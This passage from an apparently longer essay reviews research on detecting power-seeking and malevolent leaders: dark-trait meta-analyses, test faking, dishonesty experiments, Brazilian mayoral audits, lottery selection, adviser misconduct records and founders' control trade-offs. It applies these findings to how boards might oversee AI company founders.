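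Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé (2019) combined 92 samples in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, a meta-analysis of psychopathy and leadership. They found that psychopathic tendencies correlated at about 0.07 with becoming a leader and about −0.04 with being an effective one. At 0.07, someone in the top half for psychopathic tendencies has about a 52% chance of being in the top half for leadership, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. Credé told Medical Xpress (2018) that there is "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

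The averages combine different results for men and women. Men with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and were rated slightly more effective, while women with the same tendencies got worse ratings. In a summary for other psychologists, Landay and Harms conclude that organisations are failing to screen out such people, at least when they are men. The abstract, which Medical Brief reprinted, is less alarming and calls the concern possibly "overblown". Both can be true, because organisations don't seem to select much for psychopathy but don't select against it either.

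The link is stronger for narcissism. Emily Grijalva and colleagues (2015) found a correlation of about 0.16 between narcissism and becoming a leader, which they could explain by narcissists being more outgoing. The correlation between narcissism and leaders' effectiveness, as rated by bosses, peers and subordinates, was close to zero. However, the relationship was curved, with moderately narcissistic leaders doing best.

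*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples with 43,907 people. The dark traits it covered, which did not include sadism, explained a moderate amount of misconduct at work but hardly any of the differences in job performance. A dark-traits score might therefore help a board judge the risk of bullying or fraud but do little to show who would run the company well.

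Few chief executives take part in studies like these, and none of the studies measured whether leaders with high scores clung to power. The studies therefore do not show how well the tests would work for a board's purpose.

Selection methods in general also predict job performance less well than psychologists used to think. Companies see the later performance only of the people they hired, whose test scores are more alike than those of all applicants, so the correlation in the data is too low. Researchers had long corrected for this, but in 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues showed that the usual corrections were much too large. Their revised correlation with job performance was 0.31 for tests of mental ability, down from 0.51. The best method was the structured interview, in which every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers by fixed rules. Its correlation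 was 0.42, also down from 0.51. Unstructured interviews, which are probably closer to how boards choose chief executives, had a correlation of 0.19, about the same as a questionnaire on conscientiousness.

At a correlation of 0.42, a candidate in the top half on the interview has about a 64% chance of being in the top half on the job. This is the best result from a century of research on ordinary hiring, where employers can observe job performance within a year or two and have measured it many thousands of times. Nobody has comparable data on leaders who turned out to want power for its own sake.

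### Applicants who know the right answer

An applicant who reads "I tend to lack remorse" on a questionnaire knows which answer the employer wants. In Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Deniz Ones's 1999 meta-analysis, people told to fake a good personality raised their scores by between half a standard deviation and nearly a whole one. Real applicants seem to fake less. Scott Birkeland and colleagues (2006) found that applicants scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher than non-applicants on conscientiousness and emotional stability, so the average applicant would score higher than about two-thirds of non-applicants. Some of that gap may be real, since conscientious people may apply for more jobs. But Richard Griffith and colleagues retested applicants with instructions to answer honestly, and estimated that 30% to 50% had inflated their original scores.

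Faked answers are a problem for a board screening for a power motive. A power-motivated candidate values the post more than others do, so has more reason to fake, and a Machiavellian one has had more practice. Some psychologists don't worry much about faking, because a person who can work out what an employer wants may be good at the job, but that doesn't help a board trying to detect a motive.

Test designers can make faking harder by asking people to choose between two equally flattering or equally unflattering statements. This reduces score inflation, though a well-coached candidate might still guess which statement the board cares about.

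### Asking the people underneath

Another approach is to ask people who have worked with the candidate, rather than the candidate. Grijalva and colleagues' results support this. Narcissism correlated at about 0.29 with leaders' ratings of their own leadership, but the people around narcissistic leaders did not share their high opinion of themselves. In-Sue Oh and colleagues (2011) also found that observers' ratings of personality predicted job performance better than self-ratings did, and that adding self-ratings to the observers' ratings did not improve the prediction.

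In McClelland and Burnham's workshops, a sales manager called Ken Briggs (a pseudonym) suspected that the test was wrong when his stories showed a very low need for power. Then he saw his subordinates' ratings, which put his office near the bottom nationally for responsibility and organisation. He eventually admitted that he had been miserable as a manager for years. A board would worry about a high need for power rather than a low one, but the ratings in this case helped settle a question that the test alone could not.

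Ratings have weaknesses too. Colleagues see conduct but have to guess at motives, and charm or a grudge may bias their judgment. Ratings are also likely to be least frank about the most powerful people, because subordinates have reason to be careful even on an anonymous form, since in a team of six the boss can often work out who wrote what.

Former subordinates who have left the industry have less to fear or gain from what they say about a candidate. They could answer structured questions about particular events, such as who took over when the candidate was away, and whether the candidate insisted on making decisions that he or she admitted not caring about. Independent accounts of the same event from several people would be more useful than any number of integrity scores out of five.

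### The case for tests that nobody can cheat

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann worry about leaders like Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They define malevolence by high levels of the dark traits, including sadism, and want "manipulation-proof" measures of it for use on heads of government, chief executives and people whose feedback shapes powerful AI.

They argue that existing measures miss the most dangerous people. Many studies of psychopathy use prisoners, who were impulsive enough to get caught. Someone who is callous but self-controlled will stay out of prison, avoid therapists and perhaps pose as a selfless visionary. The standard psychopathy checklist gives points for impulsiveness, so this person would score lower than someone more impulsive but less dangerous.

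Their best argument is that a reliable test that everyone trusted would let people act together on suspicions they already had. Many contemporaries suspected that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were malevolent, but accusers could be dismissed as slanderers and risked reprisals. Trust in a test would be hard to build and easy to lose, though, and the test would do little to stop a dictator who already controlled the testers.

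Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that no such test exists. They consider colleagues' ratings useful but insufficient, and from a brief look at the literature they think the few "objective" personality tests have low validity. They have more hope for brain scans that could detect pleasure at another's pain. Researchers have also found differences in the brain activity, pupils and startle responses of people with dark traits when they see frightened faces or unpleasant pictures. But these are mostly small average differences between groups. Measures that people can't game also tend to be much noisier than those they can, so an ordinary questionnaire may still be better for judging one person.

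Supporters have since argued on forums for using such measures on AI company staff at hiring, before promotions and in regular reviews. They would start with smaller organisations and consider the results alongside other information rather than set a pass mark. *Risks from malevolent actors*, by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that non-malevolence could be a condition of holding political office or having influence over powerful technologies.

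Even noisy screening is better than none, as its supporters think, but only if boards treat the results as noisy. A board that relaxed its other checks because a candidate had passed would be worse off than with no screening. A failed test can also mislead, because when the trait is uncommon, even a fairly accurate test can flag more people who lack it than people who have it.

Some police forces use a test that is hard to cheat: they secretly stage a temptation, such as a lost wallet, and watch what an officer does. A board could in principle test executives in a similar way, though any who found out might never trust the board again. The test would also work less well on patient power-seekers, because they can resist a small prize.

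Rivals could misuse any of these tests. Althaus and Baumann mention that governments might brand their opponents as psychopaths. Soviet psychiatrists set a precedent by confining dissidents with a diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia". In a company, one faction on a board could commission a test of the chief executive and leak the result.

Discrimination law also limits what employers can do. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act restricts medical examinations of applicants and employees. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that Rent-A-Center, a furniture rental chain, had broken that law by using a psychiatric questionnaire, the MMPI, to decide promotions. A company may also have to justify a test that rejects one sex more often, and Althaus and Baumann note that dark traits are more common among men. In the European Union, the AI Act bans most uses of AI to infer people's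 emotions at work, which could rule out some of the physiological methods. These laws mainly protect employees and applicants. A founder who controls the company does not have to apply for the job, so there may be nobody who can require a test.

Even a perfect measure of malevolence would not measure the intrinsic power motive. It would miss a patron who loves handing out favours, and presumably the benevolent people who bought power in Gidseg's experiment. It would also flag a cruel person with no ambition. A kind ruler whom nobody can remove is still a risk, and Althaus and Baumann's test is not designed to find one. They might reasonably reply that cruelty in a ruler matters more than love of power.

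### Diagnosis from press cuttings

Since AI leaders have not volunteered for tests, commentators often judge their personalities from news reports. IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by "dark personalities"* (2023), by the business-school professor Michael Watkins, appeared the day after Altman's reinstatement at OpenAI. It quotes a magazine profile in which Altman says he keeps guns, gold and gas masks in case of disaster. Watkins writes that the account, if true, raises questions about Altman's fitness to make hugely consequential decisions about AI. This opinion rests on one quotation, which has no obvious bearing on whether Altman wants power. A reader could as easily take the stockpile as a sign that he takes catastrophes seriously. Watkins's broader point, that people with better judgement should oversee such decisions, does not depend on an assessment of Altman's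 personality.

In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked thousands of American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for office. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he was not, and most had never met him. Goldwater sued for libel and won. The episode led the American Psychiatric Association to adopt what is now called the Goldwater rule in 1973. It bars members from offering a professional opinion on a public figure whom they have not examined and who has not given permission. Some psychiatrists object that the rule silences experts when the public most needs them. But judgments based on press coverage have problems beyond the lack of an examination. Reporters choose a person's most striking remarks, sources have their own interests, and publicists promote a favorable impression. There is also no record of how many harmless executives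 would look just as bad if journalists covered them as closely.

More careful methods reduce some of these problems. *The Best Words* (Underberg, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2020) used estimates of presidents' narcissism from 177 historians, each of whom had filled in a standard personality questionnaire about a president they had studied. The historians knew the presidents' whole lives and answered the same questions, but they also knew how each presidency had turned out. Althaus and Baumann concede that historians and journalists may see more malevolence in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in those who did good. With AI executives, the outcome is still unknown, so raters are likely to rely instead on what they already think of the company.

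## Public office: who seeks it, and how conduct changes with incentives

Public office is the best-measured case of people seeking power. Governments fill thousands of similar posts under published rules and sometimes audit the officeholders, so researchers can compare people who want office with people who don't, and officials who face different incentives. Most studies measure honesty, generosity or ability rather than the intrinsic power motive. They are still useful to a board because they show how the terms of a job affect who applies and how people behave once they have it.

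### Who wants a government job

Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, asked 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results. Each point was worth half a rupee, so a student could earn from 21 rupees for reporting all ones to 126 for reporting all sixes. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but 34% of the students reported at least 173 points, a total an honest student would reach only about once in a hundred attempts.

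Students with above-median totals were 6.3 percentage points more likely than the rest to want to work for the government. The difference is only marginally significant, but the link is clearer when the analysis uses each student's exact total. Students who kept more money for themselves instead of giving it to charity were also more likely to want a government job.

Hanna and Wang tested whether the game predicted real misconduct by giving it to 165 government nurses. The prize was sweets because the researchers could not pay officials cash. Inspectors had been making surprise visits to the nurses' health centres for about two years. Nurses with above-median totals were about 7 percentage points more likely to be missing on days they were paid for. The nurses' totals did not predict whether doctors at the same centres were absent, so the link does not just reflect badly run centres.

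More obvious tests did worse. Students who lied to one another in a messaging game were no more likely to want government work, and nurses' stated opinions about bribery did not predict their attendance. A stricter entrance exam would not have helped either, because able students cheated as much as the others.

Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite pattern in Denmark, which regularly ranks among the least corrupt countries. They tested 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. Each student thought of a number, watched a die roll, and then reported their number. They did this 40 times and won money each time the reported number matched the roll. An honest student would match about one roll in six. If a student claimed 20 matches, the best estimate is that they cheated on 16 rolls (40%)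 and matched 4 of the other 24 by luck.

Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers out of eight cheated 36% of the time on average, and the rest cheated 46% of the time. The difference comes mainly from the most honest students. Among those who virtually never cheated, 53% wanted to work in public administration. The share was just under 40% among those who cheated on a third of their dice rolls, and about 35% among those who cheated on half or more.

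These are stated preferences, and students may end up in other jobs. By the end of 2017, 155 of the Danish students had graduated and started work. The gap in cheating between those who had gone into public service and the others was about the same as the gap by stated preference, but the group was too small for a statistically significant result.

### How the offer changes the pool

Hanna and Wang suggest that a person wants a government job if its salary, the satisfaction of serving the public, and whatever they could make from corruption are together worth more to them than a private salary. The job is therefore worth most to people who are willing to take bribes, if bribes are easy to take. Where officials rarely take bribes and are paid less than they could earn elsewhere, it appeals mainly to people who like the work.

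Danish public service is a job of the second kind. Graduates in the fields Barfort and colleagues studied start on about 5,000 kroner ($830) a month less in the public sector than in the private sector. Students who ranked pay among the two most important features of a job cheated 8 percentage points more than others and were 20 percentage points less likely to want public service. Students who gave more to charity were more honest and more interested in public service. Together, the pay ranking and charitable giving account for about 30% of the difference in cheating between students who wanted public service and those who did not.

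Barfort and colleagues also asked the students which sector they would choose at different levels of pay. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner a month more, those who still chose public service cheated 31% of the time, compared with 43% for those who chose the private sector. The gap narrowed as public pay rose, and reversed when the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more. This suggests that raising officials' pay would attract less honest candidates, but the students' job choices were hypothetical.

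Researchers in Mexico and Zambia randomly varied real job offers. In the Mexican study, *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi worked with a government recruitment drive that announced a monthly salary of 5,000 pesos at some sites and 3,750 at others. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, gives the sample as 1,920 people in 106 localities in its summary, *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*. Applicants took tests of intelligence, personality and motivation. The higher salary attracted people who scored better on intelligence and personality and were more inclined towards public work, so Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign that higher pay attracted less motivated applicants.

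This result may not contradict the Danish one, because the two studies measured different things. As Hanna and Wang point out, the recruitment experiments did not measure honesty. The Mexican applicants also knew they were being assessed for a public job, and those offered more money had more reason to sound dedicated.

Zambia's health ministry was recruiting for a new health care post across the country. Oriana Bandiera, who helped study the recruitment, told the American Economic Association that the ministry wanted to know whether career prospects would attract people who cared less about their communities. For *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues arranged for advertisements in some districts to emphasise a career and those in other districts to emphasise service to the community. Everyone hired then did the same job with the same prospects,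 so any later difference in performance came from who had applied and been selected.

The ministry was partly right that the career advertisements would attract less public-spirited applicants. They did on average, but the difference came only from the less talented applicants. The most talented were as public-spirited as those attracted by the other advertisements, and they got the jobs. *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters* (Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, reports that they made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings as recruits from the other advertisements. Child malnutrition fell by 25% in the areas they served.

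An offer can therefore improve the quality of the people hired even if it makes the average applicant worse. The Zambian recruiters did this by selecting for talent, which they could observe. Among the best applicants, the more talented were no less public-spirited. A board would need to know whether its more talented finalists also tend to have a stronger power motive, and nobody has measured this.

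### Able politicians

Swedish municipal politicians scored significantly higher than the population on both intelligence and leadership ability, according to an earlier draft of *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017). The opposite might be expected, because less able people give up smaller salaries to take office and able people can leave governing to others. The study tested this with records on Sweden's entire population, including all its municipal politicians and national legislators.

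Family advantages do not explain this, because politicians were still more able after controlling for family background. Their parents' incomes and occupations were also very similar to those of the whole population. Sweden did not have to trade competence for representation, mainly because its politicians from poorer families were especially able.

The Swedish study shows that a democratic system can select well for ability, which parties and voters can observe, but it does not show why these people wanted office. An able person who loves power would presumably do well in Swedish politics too, and the traits measured by the leadership scores might even help them.

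### Mayors who cannot run again

The best evidence of how officials' conduct changes with their incentives comes from Brazil. Since a constitutional change in 1997, mayors there have been able to serve up to two consecutive terms. The risk of losing the next election therefore gives first-term mayors a reason not to steal that second-term mayors lack. Second-term mayors can run again after a break, but only 12% of those in office from 2001 to 2004 won again in 2008.

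In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing municipalities chosen by public lottery. Ten to fifteen auditors spent about a week in each, examining its accounts and checking that the roads and schools the mayor claimed to have paid for existed. In Itapetinga, they found that officials had invited bids for a school lunch contract an hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother had applied in time.

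*Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) uses the audit reports on 476 municipalities to estimate how much federal money each lost to fraud, diversion and inflated bills. The 270 municipalities with first-term mayors misused an average of 5.5% of the audited money, and the 206 with second-term mayors misused 7.4%. Ferraz and Finan describe this as 27% less misuse by mayors who could run again. Adjusting for differences among the mayors and municipalities widened the gap to 2.7 percentage points, or about $55,000 per municipality.

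The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A 2007 working paper, *Electoral Accountability and Corruption in Local Governments* (Ferraz and Finan), estimated that final-term mayors misused 57% more resources than others. The later estimate was that first-term mayors misused 27% less than second-term mayors, which means second-term mayors misused about 37% more.

The two groups are different people, so selection rather than incentives could explain the gap. Perhaps corrupt towns re-elect their mayors, or politicians who are good at winning elections are also good at stealing. Ferraz and Finan tested the first possibility using close elections. A town that narrowly re-elected its mayor in 2000 should be much like one that narrowly replaced its mayor, apart from having a second-term mayor instead of a new one. Among the 328 towns where the mayor had run again, they estimated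 a gap of 2.8 to 4.7 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. Some of these estimates are imprecise, but all are in the same direction.

To test the second possibility, they compared second-term mayors with only those first-term mayors who won re-election in 2004, and who were therefore probably just as good at politics. The gap remained, both in this comparison and in one with first-term mayors who had as much political experience. They could not rule out that mayors learn to steal, but they had other evidence that incentives mattered. Violations that voters rarely notice, such as storing medicines badly, did not show the same pattern. If second-term mayors were worse people, or more practised at breaking rules, they should have committed more of these too.

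Voters had already screened the second-term mayors by watching them govern for four years and re-electing them. Ferraz and Finan use a simple model to explain why this might not have revealed much. A dishonest mayor behaves well in his first term if he values a second term more than what he could steal now. The more dishonest mayors this incentive restrains, the less a clean first term reveals about a mayor's honesty. Suppose half of all mayors are honest and 80% of the dishonest ones restrain themselves. A clean first term would then raise the probability that a mayor is honest from 50% to only 56%. If only 20% of the dishonest ones restrained themselves, it would rise to 83%.

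In the model, the value of a second term includes "ego rents", the enjoyment a politician gets from holding office. This is close to the intrinsic power motive. The more a dishonest mayor enjoys office, the more he loses if he is caught, so the better he will behave while voters can remove him. A board that can dismiss its chief executive may therefore see very good conduct from someone who loves the power of the job.

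In municipalities with local media or a local public prosecutor, first-term and second-term mayors differed little in misuse. In those without local media, the chance of re-election reduced misuse by 9 percentage points. This fits the idea that exposure and punishment can restrain leaders who no longer need votes. But none of these checks made misuse rare, and the auditors found at least one case of corruption in 79% of the municipalities.

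### Choosing leaders by lot

A more radical remedy is to choose people by lot instead of giving the job to whoever competes for it best. Athenians drew lots for public office, and oligarchs objected that this put fair representation ahead of competence (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017, *Political selection and the path to inclusive meritocracy*). The University of Basel tried a compromise in 1718, after powerful families had interfered for years in the choice of professors. Its professors shortlisted up to three candidates and then drew lots.

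Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, in *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, tested the Basel method on 864 students in Zurich, in groups of six. Everyone took a general-knowledge quiz. In a third of the groups the person with the best score became leader, in another third the experimenters drew lots among the top three, and in the rest they drew lots among all six. The leader then chose one of four ways to divide money. The fairest gave each person 210 points, worth about $23. The most selfish gave the leader 370 points and the others 10 each, which reduced the group's total from 1,260 points to 420.

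The researchers expected that winning a competition would encourage overconfident people to abuse their position, and that a lottery would remind them of their luck. Leaders counted as overconfident if they overestimated their quiz scores. The table shows how many leaders chose one of the two most selfish divisions. The figures for the other leaders and for all leaders can be calculated from the published statistics.

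| How the leader was chosen | Overconfident leaders | Other leaders | All leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best quiz score | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lot among the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
| Lot among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

As predicted, overconfident leaders behaved much better when the experimenters chose the leader by lot from the top three. In a follow-up experiment, only 4 of 56 students thought a selfish division was appropriate for a leader who had won the quiz, so the overconfident leaders had not been following a general belief that winners deserve more. But the other leaders behaved worse under the lottery, and overall behavior hardly changed. Berger and colleagues say that underconfident leaders fall outside their theory and need further study. A board that wants less selfish leaders overall would gain almost nothing from this lottery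 unless it already knew that its finalists were overconfident.

The lottery also selected less competent leaders. Leaders with the best scores answered almost seven more questions correctly than their followers, while those drawn from the top three answered about three and a half more. The loss would be smaller if the finalists were closer in ability.

The main advantage of a lottery for screening out power-seekers may be that wanting the job more doesn't help a finalist win it. The experiment could not test this, because none of the students had asked to be leader. In the invented example from earlier, power-motivated people made up 31% of those left after two promotions and 47% after three. If the third promotion went by lot, the share would stay at 31%. But this works only if everyone eligible goes into the draw, because people who want power will be overrepresented among those who put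 their own names forward.

Few organisations now choose leaders by lot. The Coptic Church chooses its pope this way from three candidates, but in 2021 Swiss voters rejected a proposal to select federal judges by lot from a pool of qualified people.

### From officials to AI founders

Founders of AI companies create their own posts instead of being elected or recruited from a pool, so changing an advertisement or a selection rule can't affect who becomes one. Investors and early employees come closest to electing a founder when they decide to join, but they are choosing whom to back more than whom to trust with power.

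The recruitment studies are more relevant to the people founders hire, some of whom will later run the company or start rivals. A company that promises recruits a chance to shape the future of humanity offers both a mission and influence, and may attract people who want either. Lower pay might deter the greedy, as it seems to in Denmark. It would do less to deter people who want power, because the job would still offer power, which would make up a larger share of its value.

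AI companies could investigate this as the Zambian ministry did. They could randomly vary whether job advertisements emphasise influence or the work itself, and ask applicants to take an anonymous test of their willingness to pay for power. No company is known to have tried this.

The lesson from Brazil also applies to founders, although they have no term limits. A founder who needs investors' money, employees' loyalty and regulators' goodwill is like a first-term mayor. One who has secured voting control, or whose company has pulled far ahead of its rivals, is more like a second-term mayor. But a mayor's last term begins on a known date, whereas a founder can become independent gradually without anyone noticing. A board should therefore ask who could have punished the founder at the time of each good deed on record. It should give more weight to conduct that investors and the press were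 unlikely to hear about, because the prospect of re-election improved only the conduct that Brazilian voters could see.

The comparison is imperfect because the mayors were taking money. A founder who is already rich may have no interest in stealing but still be unwilling to share control. The Brazilian results also suggest that a founder with a fixed date for stepping down would have less reason to please anyone in the last years before it. A company that set such a date would need other checks to remain strong until then.

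A board could use a lottery to fill posts that oversee a founder, such as seats on a safety committee, though it could hardly replace the founder that way. If outsiders drew up the list of qualified people and everyone on it went into the draw, the founder could not pack the committee with allies, and nobody could win a seat by campaigning for it.

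## Career records in business and finance

Past conduct can be a poor guide to future conduct when incentives change, as Brazil's second-term mayors showed. Records from American finance show how well it predicts future conduct when the temptations stay roughly the same.

### Advisers who offend again

Stockbrokers and most investment advisers in the United States have to disclose customer complaints, regulatory penalties and dismissals on a public register. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used this register to follow about 1.2 million people from 2005 to 2015. They defined misconduct mainly as complaints that ended in a payment to the customer, penalties from regulators, and departures after allegations. They excluded personal bankruptcies and complaints that were pending or had failed.

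By this definition, 7.28% of advisers had a misconduct record. In a typical case, a customer said that the adviser had sold an unsuitable investment or left out an important fact. The median payment was $40,000. *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2024), a more recent paper by the same economists, puts the share with a history of serious misconduct at about one in fifteen, rising to one in six in some firms and regions.

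A settlement does not prove guilt, since firms sometimes pay to get rid of a weak claim. But bad luck can't explain how many advisers have repeat incidents. Among registered advisers with a record, 38% had two or more incidents. Egan and colleagues calculate that only 6.55% would have if misconduct occurred at random.

Past offenders were about five times as likely as the average adviser to offend in a given year, even compared with colleagues at the same firm in the same county. The risk was highest soon after an offence. About 11% of offenders offended again in the following year, about 18 times the yearly rate of 0.60% for all advisers. The rate fell to roughly 4% five years after the offence and to 1.5% after nine years, which was still two and a half times the rate for all advisers.

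Malpractice cases are about as common among American doctors as misconduct is among financial advisers, but they are spread much more evenly, and more than half of doctors have had at least one. A single case is therefore weaker evidence about a doctor than a misconduct record is about an adviser. Lawsuits against the heads of large technology companies are probably more like malpractice cases, so a board that finds some in a candidate's past should check how many a blameless person in the same job would have faced.

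Firms punished misconduct fairly severely. Of advisers who committed an offence, 48% left their firm within a year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of the offenders who left found another job in the industry within a year, compared with 52% of leavers with no recent misconduct. About three-quarters of all offenders were still advising customers a year later. Those who changed firms joined employers that paid about 10% less and already employed more people with misconduct records.

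These employers could look up an applicant's history for free, and they hired the offenders anyway. A board should therefore not assume that a candidate's later employers investigated an old allegation and found it baseless, because they may have known about it and not minded.

### Private conduct as a warning sign

Few candidates for chief executive have a disciplinary record, so some researchers have looked at executives' lives outside work. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, found that chief executives and finance chiefs with a record of legal infractions were more likely to commit accounting fraud. Owning luxury goods did not predict whether executives would commit fraud themselves, but chief executives who owned them oversaw looser financial controls, and other people at their companies were more likely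 to commit fraud. A modest lifestyle is therefore some evidence about how a person runs a company, but not about their honesty.

Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*, used data that hackers had stolen in 2015 from Ashley Madison, a dating website for married people who want affairs. Because some profiles on the site were fake, they concentrated on people who had paid, and matched them by name and billing address to four groups:

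- They compared 960 male Chicago police officers who had drawn substantial complaints with officers of similar age and experience in the same districts. Of the first group, 2.9% had paid accounts, compared with 1.3% of the second.
- Among 1,319 male financial advisers with recent misconduct, 3.3% had paid accounts. The figure was 1.4% for similar advisers at the same firms with clean records.
- Of 613 people whom the Securities and Exchange Commission had sued for offences such as insider trading, 4.1% had paid accounts, compared with 2.3% of similar financial advisers. This difference was only marginally significant.
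- The fourth group was the leaders of public companies, of whom 47 chief executives (out of 2,654) and 48 finance chiefs (out of 2,797) had paid accounts. Their companies were about twice as likely as others to face a shareholder class action or to have misstated their accounts.

Among advisers with no earlier misconduct, having a paid account roughly tripled the odds of offending, so infidelity helped predict misconduct even when the official record was clean. The result for company leaders also held after adjusting for legal infractions of the kind Davidson and colleagues studied. Other senior executives' use of the site had no relation to misconduct at their companies. This suggests that leaders' own conduct mattered more than a generally permissive culture, though Griffin and colleagues could not rule out that badly behaved companies choose such leaders.

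They conclude that ethics depend less on the situation than many people think. The Brazilian audits seem to suggest the opposite, but both findings can be right. Character may influence who breaks the rules under a given set of incentives, even if the incentives also influence how much everyone breaks them.

### Most flagged people do nothing wrong

A small risk is usually still small after it doubles. The table shows what a board that saw one of these warning signs could infer about the next year. The figure for advisers with a paid account is a rough estimate combining the results of the two studies.

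| Warning sign | Yearly risk overall | Yearly risk with the sign | Clean in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser with an offence last year | 0.60% | 11% | 89 in 100 |
| Adviser with any past offence | 0.60% | about 3% | 97 in 100 |
| Adviser with a paid account | 0.60% | a little over 1% | almost 99 in 100 |
| Company whose chief executive or finance chief had a paid account | 5.6% | about 11% | 89 in 100 |

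Of every 10,000 advisers, 728 have a record, and about 60 will offend in a typical year. If advisers with a record offend at five times the average rate, they will account for about 22 of those 60. Expelling everyone with a record would therefore stop about 22 offenders, miss the 38 whose records had been clean, and remove 706 people who would have done nothing wrong that year. Screening for infidelity would miss far more offenders, because about 93% of the advisers with misconduct had never used the site, even for free.

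The flagged group looks worse over a longer period, since 38% of registered advisers with a record have offended at least twice, though most have offended only once.

Whether such a weak sign is worth using depends on how easily the person can be replaced. A saver loses almost nothing by picking an adviser with a clean record, so avoiding a fivefold risk is sensible even if it is unfair to most of the advisers avoided. A board with three credible finalists for chief executive loses much more by rejecting one. Investigating candidates' marriages would also be a serious intrusion. Griffin and colleagues defend their use of the stolen data by saying it was already public, but they studied thousands of people and named none.

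### What founders give up to stay in charge

Misconduct records measure dishonesty and recklessness more than a wish for power. Founders' decisions about who will control their company are more relevant to power-seeking. A founder usually needs money and experienced colleagues, and the people who can provide them want some control in return.

Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, measured this trade-off with surveys of 6,130 American technology and life sciences startups from 2005 to 2012. Each company scored from 0 to 2, with one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if the founders and other insiders held more than half of the board seats. Wasserman compared this score with the company's value at its latest round of investment, calculated as the price per share multiplied by the number of shares before the new money came in.

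About half of the companies answered the survey more than once, so Wasserman could compare each with itself at different times, which removes any fixed differences in quality between companies. In this comparison, each level of control that founders gave up went with a valuation 17.1% higher. A comparison across all the companies, adjusting for things like age, location and the founders' experience, gave 22.0%. Equivalently, each level that founders kept went with a valuation 14.6% lower in the first comparison and 18.0% lower in the second. Companies also raised 36% to 51% more capital for each level that founders gave up.

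The pattern appeared only in companies at least three years old. Wasserman's explanation is that a founder is often the best person to develop the first product, but the company later needs somebody who can build a sales force and manage several departments.

Lew Cirne founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997 and gave investors three of its five board seats. The investors replaced him as chief executive, and his successor sold the company for $375 million. Cirne admitted he could never have achieved this himself, but he regretted the decisions that had cost him the job. At his next company, New Relic, he funded the business himself for as long as he could and made sure he kept control of the board and remained chief executive.

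Founders who knowingly make their company less valuable by staying in charge resemble the volunteers who paid to choose between two equally good outcomes for strangers. The sums are much larger than 14 pence. For a company worth $100 million, one level of control would cost about $15 million to $18 million.

### Other reasons to keep control

Keeping control may not cost the founder anything, however. Wasserman measured the value of companies, not of founders' shares in them. Suppose a company would be worth $100 million if its founder gave up a level of control and $82 million if she did not. If she kept control and her current half of the company, her stake would be worth $41 million. If she gave up that control to bring in investors and her share fell to 40%, her stake would be worth $40 million, slightly less than if she had kept control.

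Founders of weaker companies may also keep control because nobody asks them to give it up. Good investors and experienced executives have little reason to join a company with poor prospects, so its founder stays in charge. Comparing each company with itself over time only partly solves this problem, because a company's prospects change. If a startup's product begins to sell, investors may buy in at a high price and demand board seats in the same year. Wasserman accepts that cause and effect could run in either direction. The title of strategy+business' summary for managers, *For Startups, Giving Up Control Is Key to Creating Value*, overstates the evidence.

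Other founders stay to protect a mission. A founder who thinks investors would rush a dangerous product to market has a good reason to keep control of the board, even if that makes the company worth less. This is a common argument for founder control in AI, and a power-motivated founder could use it just as easily. One test is how the founder responds to an offer that protects the mission but not the founder's position, such as moving the deciding votes to an independent foundation. A refusal would suggest that the mission is not the main reason, although the founder might honestly doubt that the foundation would resist pressure from investors.

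Many founders, like most of the students in Cologne, simply want to be their own boss. Wasserman cites research finding that independence and challenge mattered more than money to MIT graduates who started technology companies. Founders may also be avoiding risk, since venture capitalists tend to press for very fast growth, which makes complete failure more likely. In an AI company, resisting that pressure could also be safer for everyone else.

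Finally, founders who keep control may make more money later. The valuation in a funding round is a forecast, and a founder who expects better results than the investors do will think it too low. Private equity firms bought New Relic in 2023 for about $6.5 billion, many times what Wily had sold for. Mark Zuckerberg has kept a majority of the votes at Meta while it has grown into one of the most valuable companies in the world. These two successes make it hard to treat keeping control as a financial sacrifice, though they do not show that founder control is good for companies.

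The typical startup in Wasserman's sample had 26 employees and had raised $7 million, whereas leading AI companies raise billions, and their founders can often dictate terms. Even in that sample, founders who had started a company before kept more control and had more valuable companies, probably because investors were more eager to back them. A founder's control of a famous AI company may therefore reflect only a strong bargaining position.

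A single negotiation can be more informative than the average across thousands of companies. If an investor offered one price with a board majority and another without, the difference comes close to measuring willingness to pay for control. The reasons founders gave each other at the time also help, and an unusual amount of such evidence survives from the 2017 contest for control of OpenAI.

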